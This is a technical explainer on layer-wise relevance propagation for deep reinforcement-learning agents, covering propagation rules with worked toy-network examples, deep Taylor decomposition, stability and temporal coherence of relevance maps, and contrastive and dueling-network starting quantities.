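# Layer-wise relevance propagation for deep reinforcement-learning agents: how it works, and how stable it is under noise and over time

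## Deep reinforcement-learning agents and maps of input relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the output, a number, and works backwards through the network's layers until each part of the input has a share of that number. Researchers first used LRP on image classifiers, and others have since applied it to deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error to do tasks such as playing a game or moving a robot arm. For an agent, the result is a relevance map, a picture or list of scores showing how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output for the chosen action.

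Slight noise in the input can change which parts of it a relevance map highlights, and maps from successive moments may not give a coherent account of what the agent is doing. Both weaknesses limit what can be learned from these maps.

### The agent and its values

At each time step in reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which may well be zero. In an Atari game, the observation comes from the screen and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network.

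An observation can leave out relevant information, as when a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) therefore uses "state" for the full situation and "observation" for the partial information the agent receives, though much of the literature uses "state" for both.

Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set that factor to 0.99 for an agent that learned 49 Atari games, so a point scored 100 steps later was worth about 0.37 of a point scored immediately.

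*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions of action value, state value and advantage. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in that situation, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that situation.

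For example, Mnih and colleagues published their Pong agent's action values over one rally. While the ball is approaching, every action has a value of about 0.7. A moment later, the paddle has to go up to meet the ball. The value of "up" stays high, while the value of "down" drops to −0.9 because going down would lose the point. If "up" still has a value of 0.7 and we ignore the other actions, a policy that chooses between the two with equal probability gives a state value of −0.1 and advantages of +0.8 for "up" and −0.8 for "down". If the policy always goes up and the two action values stay the same, the state value is 0.7, and the advantages are zero for "up" and −1.6 for "down".

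In the earlier moment when every action was worth 0.7, though, the advantages are all close to zero, so the 0.7 for "up" almost entirely reflects a promising rally rather than the benefit of going up. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) identifies this mixture of state value and action value in one output as a reason why explanations of agents are particularly hard to evaluate.

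### Two kinds of network

Most work on explaining agents uses the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues or something close to it. Its input is the four most recent frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Stacking the frames lets the network detect motion. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the image (32 filters in the first layer, 64 in each of the others). They are followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units and a fully connected output layer with one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Every hidden layer sets negative values to zero. The outputs are action values, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from a small share of random moves. It chooses on every fourth frame of a 60-hertz video, so one second of play contains fifteen decisions and could yield fifteen relevance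 maps.

Some agents don't compute action values. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) contrasts value-based methods like this one with policy-based methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjust the policy directly.

*Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) studies networks that control a robot arm. They take in a camera image and the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, and output a torque for each motor. The convolutional layers reduce the image to a set of feature points, which the fully connected layers combine with the joint readings. A seven-jointed arm needs seven torques at once, and each can take any value in a range, so the network doesn't choose from a fixed list of actions. Joint angles and torques also centre on zero, so inputs and outputs can both be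 negative. Attribution methods built for classifiers generally assume that both are positive, but a strongly negative torque is a hard push in the opposite direction.

These robot networks learned by guided policy search, which trains a network to follow trajectories that an optimiser has already worked out. This is quite different from learning a game from its score. The simulated arm in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), which was trained with PPO, is more like the game-playing agents. It combines vision with readings from its joints and drives 26 muscles.

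### Saliency maps and what LRP adds

A saliency map is any picture or list that shows how much each input feature mattered to a network's output. Beylier and colleagues sort the methods for making saliency maps into three families.

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how the output changes. For example, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur one small region of the frame at a time in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Relevance propagation methods, which include LRP, pass the output itself back through the layers, using a rule to divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.

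A toy network with two inputs and the output 2x₁ + x₂ shows that these are different measurements. When x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.5, the output is 0.7. The gradients are 2 and 1, so a gradient map ranks x₁ first. Propagation splits the 0.7 according to each input's contribution, giving 0.2 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, which reverses the ranking. Perturbation by setting each input to zero in turn lowers the output by the same amounts, 0.2 and 0.5, but only because this network is a weighted sum. In a deep network with rectified layers, perturbation and propagation can disagree too.

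LRP divides the network's output among its inputs by conserving relevance. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) describes this conservation as each unit passing on all the relevance it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If the action value of "up" is 0.7, the shares of the 28,224 input numbers should add up to 0.7. The values in a gradient map need not add up to the action value. LRP also needs only a backward pass, whereas perturbation methods must run the network again for every altered region.

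LRP maps also tend to be tidier, which makes them easier to read. On a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that the gradient and perturbation methods they tested placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while LRP concentrated more of it on the balls, paddles and scores. Tidier maps aren't necessarily accurate, however, and nobody has an independent record of how much each pixel mattered to check them against.

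Such maps also depend on which output they start from. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate streams for state value and advantage, then made gradient maps of both on the driving game Enduro. The state-value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank on an open road but showed large gradients when a car was immediately ahead, which is when steering matters.

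### A division is not a cause or a plan

A map divides a number among the inputs, and a bright region does not by itself show what strategy the agent has learned. A well-known strategy in Breakout is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show a saliency map that is bright on such a tunnel, which could suggest that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. But when they mirrored the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side, the bright patch did not move with it. The same was true when they also mirrored the ball and paddle, so the presence of a tunnel alone does not explain the bright patch.

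Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three were backed by further experimental evidence. Their own experiments covered gradient, perturbation and object-masking maps, so they don't measure LRP's accuracy. But the weak step is the inference people make from "this region is bright" to "the agent has this concept and acts on it", and they can make it just as easily from an LRP map. Beylier and colleagues, who rely mainly on LRP, agree that attention profiles alone cannot establish that a policy uses the features they highlight, and they pair the maps with tests of behaviour.

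A relevance map also doesn't show an agent's plan. An action value represents expected future reward, but the network computes it from the current observation, so LRP can only distribute it among current inputs. Nothing in the map represents a return shot two seconds from now, for example. Image classifiers don't have this limitation because their task ends with the label, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next, and people usually want to understand a stretch of its behaviour. Saulières counts 90 works that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences.

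### Noise, time and three standards for a map

Flicker occurs in Atari games because the console could draw only a limited number of moving objects at once. Some objects therefore appear only in even frames and others only in odd ones. Mnih and colleagues removed the flicker by taking the higher value of each pixel across two consecutive frames. Other disturbances, such as jitter from a cheap sensor, have no similarly simple fix.

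Suppose one background pixel flickers in Pong. The value of "up" drops from 0.70 to 0.69, and the agent still moves up. But the brightest part of the relevance map shifts from the ball to the agent's own paddle, so an observer gets two different explanations for what looks like the same decision.

Now suppose there is no noise. Two observations a fifteenth of a second apart are nearly identical, except that the ball has moved a few pixels. The agent moves up both times, but the map for the first observation highlights the ball and the map for the second highlights the opponent's paddle. We can't tell from the two maps whether the network switched cues or the change comes from how the method divides relevance.

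A sudden change in relevance can be appropriate. When Kim and Choi moved the target while a robot arm was reaching for it, the share of relevance on the arm's position dropped abruptly and the shares on the camera image and the velocities rose. The position share recovered several steps later. The abrupt shift was better than a smooth one would have been, because the image helps locate the moved target and the arm's position does not.

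A map can be judged separately on its faithfulness, stability and temporal coherence. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network's output depends on. According to Cheng and colleagues, the usual test is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the agent's performance suffers. Stability is how little the map changes when a single observation is altered slightly, as by sensor noise. Temporal coherence applies to successive steps, between which the game has moved on, and means that the maps change only as much as the agent's reasons for acting do.

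A map can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a method might only outline the edges of whatever is on the screen, a suspected problem that Beylier and colleagues refer to as the "edge detector effect". Its maps would barely change under faint noise and would change smoothly as the game progressed, but they would look the same for an untrained network and so would not explain the agent's decisions.

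A map can also be faithful but unstable because the agent itself is fragile. If a flickering pixel shifts the network's reliance from the ball to the paddle, an accurate map has to change too, and the fault lies with the agent. Stability under noise doesn't guarantee coherence over time either, since a map might stay nearly the same under every small disturbance of a frame and still change abruptly when the ball crosses the middle of the court.

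The least obvious case is a map that is faithful but still incoherent. If the opponent's paddle drifts out of position while the ball comes in high, every action value rises because the agent's prospects in the rally have improved. A faithful map of the value of "up" therefore shifts towards the opponent's paddle. But the agent still chooses up over down because the ball is high, so the map is misleading as an explanation of that choice.

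## How relevance is passed back through a network

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it by a set of conditions instead of a single formula. LRP is therefore a family of methods, which can give quite different maps of the same decision.

### Messages between neurons

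The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the output, such as the action value of "left". Each neuron then divides its relevance into messages, one for each neuron that feeds it. Let j be a neuron in one layer and i a neuron in the layer below, closer to the input. Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their relevances, and mᵢⱼ is the message from j down to i. The messages have to meet two conditions:

- Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = Rⱼ: the messages leaving a neuron add up to the relevance it holds.
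- Rᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ: a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it.

Conservation follows in two lines:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ (by the second condition)

= Σⱼ Σᵢ mᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ (by swapping the sums and using the first condition)

Repeating the step down to the input shows that the finished map adds up to the output.

Because relevance is conserved, it can be added up over any region, such as the pixels of the ball. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used such sums to track how much relevance different parts of the screen received during an Atari game. To display a relevance map, they summed the relevance of the four stacked frames and divided every pixel by the largest absolute value. The pixel values then lie between −1 and 1 and no longer show how large the action value was.

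In most networks, relevance is conserved only approximately. A neuron usually adds a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, so part of the result comes from the bias. Bach and colleagues let the bias absorb that part of the relevance, or spread it over the inputs if the total has to stay the same from layer to layer.

The two conditions don't fix the size of any single message. That is the job of a propagation rule.

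### The basic rule on a small network

The simplest rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and the weight from i to j is wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The sum of all contributions to j, plus any bias, is zⱼ. The basic rule, also known as LRP-0 or the z-rule, is

mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input that supplied a third of the sum gets a third of the relevance, and an input whose contribution had the opposite sign to the sum gets a share with the opposite sign.

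A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ = 1.0 stand for the ball, x₂ = 0.5 for the paddle and x₃ = 0.1 for the background. There are two hidden units and two action values, with no biases (ReLU sets negative values to zero):

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 1.5
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃) = 0.1
- Q_left = h₁ + 3h₂ = 1.8
- Q_right = 0.5h₁ + 10h₂ = 1.75

The agent goes left because 1.8 is the higher value. To explain that value, the method splits the relevance of 1.8 into 1.5 for h₁ and 0.3 for h₂, the amounts they contributed.

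Relevance then passes from the hidden units to the inputs. The ball contributed 2.0 to h₁ and the paddle −0.5. These add up to 1.5, which equals the relevance of h₁, so its messages are 2.0 and −0.5. The contributions to h₂ were −1.0 from the ball, 1.0 from the paddle and 0.1 from the background. They add up to 0.1, but the relevance of h₂ is 0.3, so each contribution is multiplied by three, giving messages of −3.0, 3.0 and 0.3. The messages to each input add up to −1.0 for the ball, 2.5 for the paddle and 0.3 for the background, a total of 1.8.

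According to this map, the paddle is the main reason for the value of "left", and the ball counts against it. The calculation also shows the rule's weakness. Unit h₂ supplied only a sixth of the action value, yet it sends the two largest messages in the network because its inputs almost cancel out. Bach and colleagues warn that the basic rule's messages can grow without limit when zⱼ is close to zero.

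### Why the basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same map as multiplying each input by its gradient. To see why, suppose that every neuron in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

Rⱼ = hⱼ · ∂Q/∂hⱼ

This is true of the output neuron, whose gradient is 1. For the layer below, the basic rule gives

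Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · hⱼ · ∂Q/∂hⱼ

If neuron j is active, hⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel, leaving xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂Q/∂hⱼ. If it is inactive, it passes back neither relevance nor gradient. By the chain rule, summing these terms over j gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂Q/∂xᵢ. The same step applies at each layer down to the input.

In the small network, both hidden units are active, so Q_left simplifies to −x₁ + 5x₂ + 3x₃ near this observation. The gradients are −1, 5 and 3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives −1.0, 2.5 and 0.3 again. With biases, the equality still holds if each bias counts as part of zⱼ, but the map then sums to the output minus the biases' share.

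A map made entirely with the basic rule therefore adds no information beyond the gradient map and the frame, and it shares the gradient's problems. In deep networks, the gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs, an effect called shattered gradients. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues say that these fluctuations make basic-rule maps noisy, and advise using the rule only for simple functions such as the top layers of a network.

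### Rules that limit cancellation

Most of the other rules change how positive and negative contributions offset each other. In the table, zᵢⱼ⁺ equals the contribution zᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron j. zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. Each map explains Q_left. It uses the named rule between the inputs and the hidden units, and the basic rule above the hidden units.

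| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ sent to input i | Ball | Paddle | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | −1.00 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.1 | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.80 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | as above | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | αzᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − βzᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | 2.70 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
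| Z-plus | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| W-squared | wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ² | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator (or subtracts it if zⱼ is negative) to keep it from reaching zero. The constant absorbs relevance, mostly from neurons whose inputs are weak or contradictory. In the small network, h₂ loses half of its relevance and h₁ only about 6%, which turns the ball's share from negative to positive. However, 0.24 of the action value is lost from the map, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for fully connected layers near the output.

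The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. It preserves total relevance, and a moderate γ lets opposing evidence show without dominating the map. But the result depends heavily on γ. At 0.1 the paddle has more than twice the ball's relevance, while at 1 the ball has about five times the paddle's. The ranking switches at a γ of roughly 0.16, although the agent is the same. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) point out in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* that a small γ can also leave the denominator close to zero.

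The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. It distributes α times the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and subtracts β times that relevance from the negative ones. To conserve relevance, α − β must equal 1. (Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1 because they give β the opposite sign.) The rule never divides by a sum in which positive and negative terms cancel, and it lets the user set the weight given to opposing evidence.

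However, that weight can be out of proportion. The paddle lowered h₁ by only 0.5, but it receives the entire β part, −1.5, because it is the only negative contributor. Such exaggerations can build up over many layers. Binder and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total positive relevance in a map. The limit equals the output when β = 0 and is 512 times the output for five layers with β = 1, though real maps may stay far below that figure.

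Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which the gamma rule approaches as γ grows. The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, so if the output is positive, no input gets negative relevance. For "left", all of h₁'s 1.5 goes to the ball, and h₂'s 0.3 goes to the paddle and the background in the ratio 1.0 to 0.1. The rule has no parameter to set, and Samek and colleagues suggest it as a default for the hidden layers of an unfamiliar ReLU network.

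Z-plus maps can't show that an input counted against the output. They can also change little from one output to another. For "right", the z-plus map of the small network is (0.75, 0.91, 0.09) and the basic map is (−9.0, 9.75, 1.0). The z-plus map differs from the one for "left" only because the output determines how much relevance h₁ and h₂ start with. In both cases, all of h₁'s relevance goes to the ball. In a deep network, this fixed division is repeated layer after layer, and the differences between outputs can average out.

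According to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), relevance maps for image classifiers do not change with the class being explained if z-plus is used in every layer. They do change if z-plus is used only in the convolutional layers and other rules are used elsewhere. But even then, the convolutional part of the map has a fixed pattern that the upper layers can only scale up or down. In a game-playing agent, the equivalent failure would be for the maps for "left" and "right" to look the same.

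### The input layer of an Atari agent

For Atari frames, the lowest layer of the network needs a different rule from the layers above it. A black pixel has the value zero, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight, and every rule based on contributions gives it no relevance. Because much of an Atari screen is black, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the w-squared rule for the lowest layer of their agents and z-plus for the upper layers.

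The w-squared rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixel values. In the small network, the weights into h₂ are −1, 2 and 1, and their squares are 1, 4 and 1, so the background gets a sixth of h₂'s relevance. Under the z-plus rule, the background gets an eleventh, and would get less if it were darker.

The w-squared rule solves the problem of black pixels but makes the map less precise, because a pixel can receive relevance only because it has a strong weight. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) saw this in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, where they trained a network with one hidden layer to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Their w-squared maps put most relevance on the correct digit but were blurred and not quite aligned with its strokes. A related rule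 that accounts for the permitted range of pixel values gave maps that were still blurred but well aligned.

The flat rule ignores the weights as well and gives every input of a neuron the same share. In the small network, the resulting map is useless because both hidden units are connected to all three inputs. But a first-layer neuron in an Atari network receives input from only a small patch of the screen, so a flat map can still show which patches mattered, though not what mattered within them. Lapuschkin and colleagues list the flat rule as an alternative to w-squared for the bottom layers of their agents.

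More recent work on agents follows the same approach. Beylier and colleagues use w-squared for the first layer of all their networks. In later layers, they use z-plus for Atari and their custom Pong, but α = 2 and β = 1 for their simulated arm, because that network's inputs can be negative and its hidden units let some negative values through.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues later provided a mathematical justification with deep Taylor decomposition, which derives rules from the first-order Taylor expansion. This expansion approximates a function by taking its value at a reference point and adding, for each input, the gradient at that point times the input's change from it. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, the added terms make up the whole approximation and can serve as relevances.

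A single expansion of an entire deep network works badly. Samek and colleagues explain that there are many root points but few meaningful ones, and that shattered gradients make the result noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore carries out a separate, much simpler expansion at each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, cⱼ. An active ReLU neuron is just a weighted sum, so the expansion has no higher-order terms, and the message to input i is

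mᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · wᵢⱼ · cⱼ

where x̃ᵢ is the value of input i at the reference point. Different reference points lead to different rules. For h₂ the constant is 3, since it has an activation of 0.1 and a relevance of 0.3.

The basic rule corresponds to a root point where every input is zero, as *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016) explains. Each input's distance from that point is then its own value, and the messages are −3.0, 3.0 and 0.3.

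For z-plus, the ball's value stays at 1.0 while the paddle's and background's values shrink in proportion until h₂ reaches zero, with the paddle at about 0.455 and the background at about 0.091. The ball receives no relevance because its value doesn't change. The paddle's value falls by 0.045, which is multiplied by its weight of 2 and the constant of 3 to give a relevance of 0.27.

The epsilon rule uses a point between zero and the actual inputs. With ε = 0.1, the point for h₂ is halfway. This isn't quite a root, because h₂ still has an activation of 0.05 there. Multiplying this by 3 gives 0.15, the relevance that h₂ loses under the epsilon rule. The w-squared rule uses the nearest root in any direction, even if that means raising some inputs. The gamma rule also has a derivation of this kind, but the alpha-beta rule has one only when β is zero.

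Seen this way, the basic rule compares the observation with a blank one, whereas z-plus compares it with one in which the supporting inputs are just weak enough to switch the neuron off. Samek and colleagues argue that a nearby point of comparison is better, because a blank observation is far from the actual one and so brings irrelevant factors into the explanation.

The argument has two weak points. First, the constant cⱼ is exact at the output but only approximate in earlier layers, where a neuron's relevance also depends on other neurons. Second, the theory doesn't determine which root point to use, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* objects that there is no principled way to select one, which leaves the choice of rule to the user. Deep Taylor decomposition clarifies what each rule measures, but a user who already prefers a rule can usually find a root point to support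 it.

### Why valid rules disagree

For the same decision, the basic rule ranks the paddle first and the ball last, while z-plus ranks the ball first. Both calculations are correct, but they treat the ball's two opposite effects on Q_left differently. The ball adds 2.0 through h₁, but it also lowers h₂ by 1.0, which subtracts 3.0 because h₂ has a weight of 3. The basic rule includes both effects and gives the ball −1.0, whereas z-plus includes only the ball's positive contribution to h₁ and so attributes most of the value to the ball.

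Removing inputs and recalculating does not settle the disagreement between the two rules. Without the ball, h₁ falls to zero, h₂ rises to 1.1, and Q_left rises from 1.8 to 3.3, which fits the basic rule's result that the ball was lowering the value. But removing the paddle instead also raises Q_left, to 2.0, even though both rules give the paddle positive relevance. Removal measures something different from either rule because hidden units switch on and off as inputs disappear. It also relies on a reference point, a screen without a ball, that the agent may never have encountered in training.

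Every weight in the network is already known, but there is no agreed definition of an input's contribution when inputs reinforce and suppress one another. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical definition of an explanation has been commonly accepted. Conservation is far from sufficient as a definition. Montavon and colleagues note that a map could spread the output evenly over all pixels, or put all of it on the first pixel, and still have the right total and no negative values.

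Even when the true laws behind the data are known, there is no single correct explanation map. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. They used the equations to build reference explanations, but needed a different reference for each family of explanation methods because the families measure different things.

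They also compared the network's own maps with one another. Gradient-times-input maps had a correlation of 0.95 with both epsilon and gamma maps, but only 0.68 with z-plus maps, even though only one layer used z-plus. This was a small forecasting network, not an agent, so the figures don't carry over to Atari. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used z-plus in every layer above the first to explain their agents, as Beylier and colleagues did for their Atari agents, and a different rule could have changed which objects stood out.

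## Starting from an agent's output: action values, advantages and motor commands

When an image classifier labels a picture "cat", the obvious number for LRP to start from is the network's score for "cat". A score of zero marks the boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", so dividing the score among the pixels partly explains the label.

An action value is a forecast of reward and has no such boundary. The agent picks the action with the highest value. It will go left at a value of 1.8 if going right has a value of 1.75, and also at −3 if going right has a value of −4. In both cases, LRP explains the value of going left relative to zero.

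*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that users should choose the reference value for outputs like this, because it is part of the question they are asking. In the paper's example of an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, the two bidders get about equal credit for the selling price relative to zero, but only the higher bidder gets any credit relative to a base price of 1,000.

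Subtracting a reference value from the output isn't enough to explain the difference, because the inputs keep the same relevances. In the small network from the previous section, Q_left is 1.8 and Q_right is 1.75. Suppose we lower the bias of the first output by 1.75 to ask why "left" is worth 1.8 and not 1.75. Letzgus and colleagues point out that LRP treats a bias as an unexplained share. The ball, paddle and background would therefore keep their relevances of −1.0, 2.5 and 0.3, and the bias would take the remaining −1.75. For a general regression network, Letzgus and colleagues suggest retraining it around the reference value or rewriting its last layers. There is an easier way for an agent, because the values of the other actions are also outputs of the network and have relevance maps of their own.

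### One decision, several starting quantities

The table uses the basic rule throughout and explains the same decision in the small network from five starting quantities.

| Starting quantity | Value | Ball | Paddle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q_left | 1.800 | −1.00 | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| Q_right | 1.750 | −9.00 | 9.75 | 1.00 |
| Q_left − Q_right | 0.050 | 8.00 | −7.25 | −0.70 |
| Average of the two action values | 1.775 | −5.00 | 6.13 | 0.65 |
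| Q_left minus that average | 0.025 | 4.00 | −3.63 | −0.35 |

In the map of Q_left, the ball counts against going left, but it counts against going right far more, so it is the only input that favours "left" in the map of the difference. Someone who wanted to know why the agent went left instead of right would draw the wrong conclusion from the first row. This is because the first row is the sum of the last two, in which the ball takes 5.0 off the average value of the two actions and adds 4.0 to the lead that "left" has over that average.

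The last row is an advantage only for a policy that picks both actions equally often. If the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, as in the earlier Pong example, and there is no relevance for LRP to distribute. In this context, "advantage" usually means an action's value minus the plain average over all actions.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, show the problem with raw action values using a chess position where White's bishop traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so a map based on the value of the bishop move highlights that queen. Their method removes pieces and measures the change in the move's softmax share of all the action values, which stays the same if every value falls by the same amount. It also discounts pieces whose removal mainly changes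 how the other moves compare with each other. Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with these maps and 57% without a map. The result supports explaining the choice of action, but it is not evidence about LRP because the maps come from a perturbation method.

When two actions are nearly tied, the difference between their values can be the small remainder of large opposing effects. In the third row, for example, relevances of 8.00, −7.25 and −0.70 add up to only 0.05. Rescaling the map for display hides how narrow the margin was.

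The user also has to choose the alternative action. The runner-up is a natural choice, but Atari games often have actions that do the same thing. In a Pong rally, moving up has the same effect with or without pressing the fire button, so the difference between the values of those two actions explains nothing of interest.

With z-plus, the result also depends on whether the subtraction comes before or after propagation. Subtracting the z-plus map for "right" from the one for "left" gives 0.75 for the ball, −0.64 for the paddle and −0.06 for the background. Alternatively, z-plus can start from an added output unit that computes Q_left − Q_right. This unit's inputs contribute 0.75 through h₁ and −0.70 through h₂, so h₁ receives the whole 0.05 and passes it all to the ball.

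In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) subtract one finished relevance map from another. They explained three well-known image classifiers using the z-plus rule in every layer above the first, and found that the maps for a network's top three classes were almost identical. A map for ten randomly chosen classes looked the same too. To fix this, they spread the chosen class's score evenly over all the other classes, propagate it back to make a second map, and subtract that map from the first. They then set negative values to zero, so the final map's values no longer add up to any output of the network.

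### Policy logits

Policy-based agents have no action values to start from. If the agent has a fixed list of actions, the policy network outputs a number called a logit for each one, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no meaningful zero. A relevance map of one logit can therefore include relevance that doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

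The difference between two logits does have a clear meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. If "left" has a logit of 2 and "right" a logit of 1, the agent goes left about 2.7 times as often as right, whatever the other logits are.

Starting from the probability itself builds in the comparison, but at a price. For two options with logits z₁ and z₂, *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), a paper on classifying tumours, gives the gradient of the first probability as

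∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

This is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain. The factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the map fades when the agent is surest of its action. The paper therefore recommends starting from logits.

When there are more than two options, the gradient of a probability compares the chosen option with each alternative, weighted by that alternative's own probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) calls this a weighted contrastive explanation, which a single logit does not provide. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a case where equal weighting puts relevance on the wrong input, because equal penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the correct hidden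 unit. An advantage measured against the plain average also weights every alternative equally, including moves the agent would never make. These papers study classifiers, so how much the weighting matters for agents is an open question.

Beylier and colleagues add an intermediate step. They propagate relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of it. They then compute a separate map for each of these neurons, starting from a relevance of 1, and add up the maps in proportion to the neurons' relevance. Propagation is linear in the starting relevance, so the sum is an ordinary LRP map without the contributions of the dropped neurons. The separate maps also show which inputs drive each neuron.

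### Dividing relevance in a dueling network

In Wang and colleagues' dueling network, two fully connected branches follow the shared convolutional layers. One outputs a single number S for the situation, and the other outputs a number A(a) for each action. The network combines them as

Q(a) = S + A(a) − mean(A)

Without the last term, the split would be arbitrary, because adding 10 to S and subtracting 10 from every A(a) would give the same action values. With it, the centred advantages, A(a) − mean(A), average to zero, so S is the average of the action values. In the earlier Pong example, where "up" was worth 0.7 and "down" −0.9, S would be −0.1 and the centred advantage of "up" would be 0.8. Because S is the same for every action, the agent needs only the advantage branch to choose one.

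Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, adapted LRP to this design. Explaining each branch separately would give two maps that don't add up to the action value. They therefore divide the action value between the branches in the style of z-plus, counting only positive contributions:

S⁺ = max(0, S)

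A⁺ = max(0, A(a) − mean(A))

Relevance of the state-value branch = Q(a) · S⁺ / (S⁺ + A⁺)

Relevance of the advantage branch = Q(a) · A⁺ / (S⁺ + A⁺)

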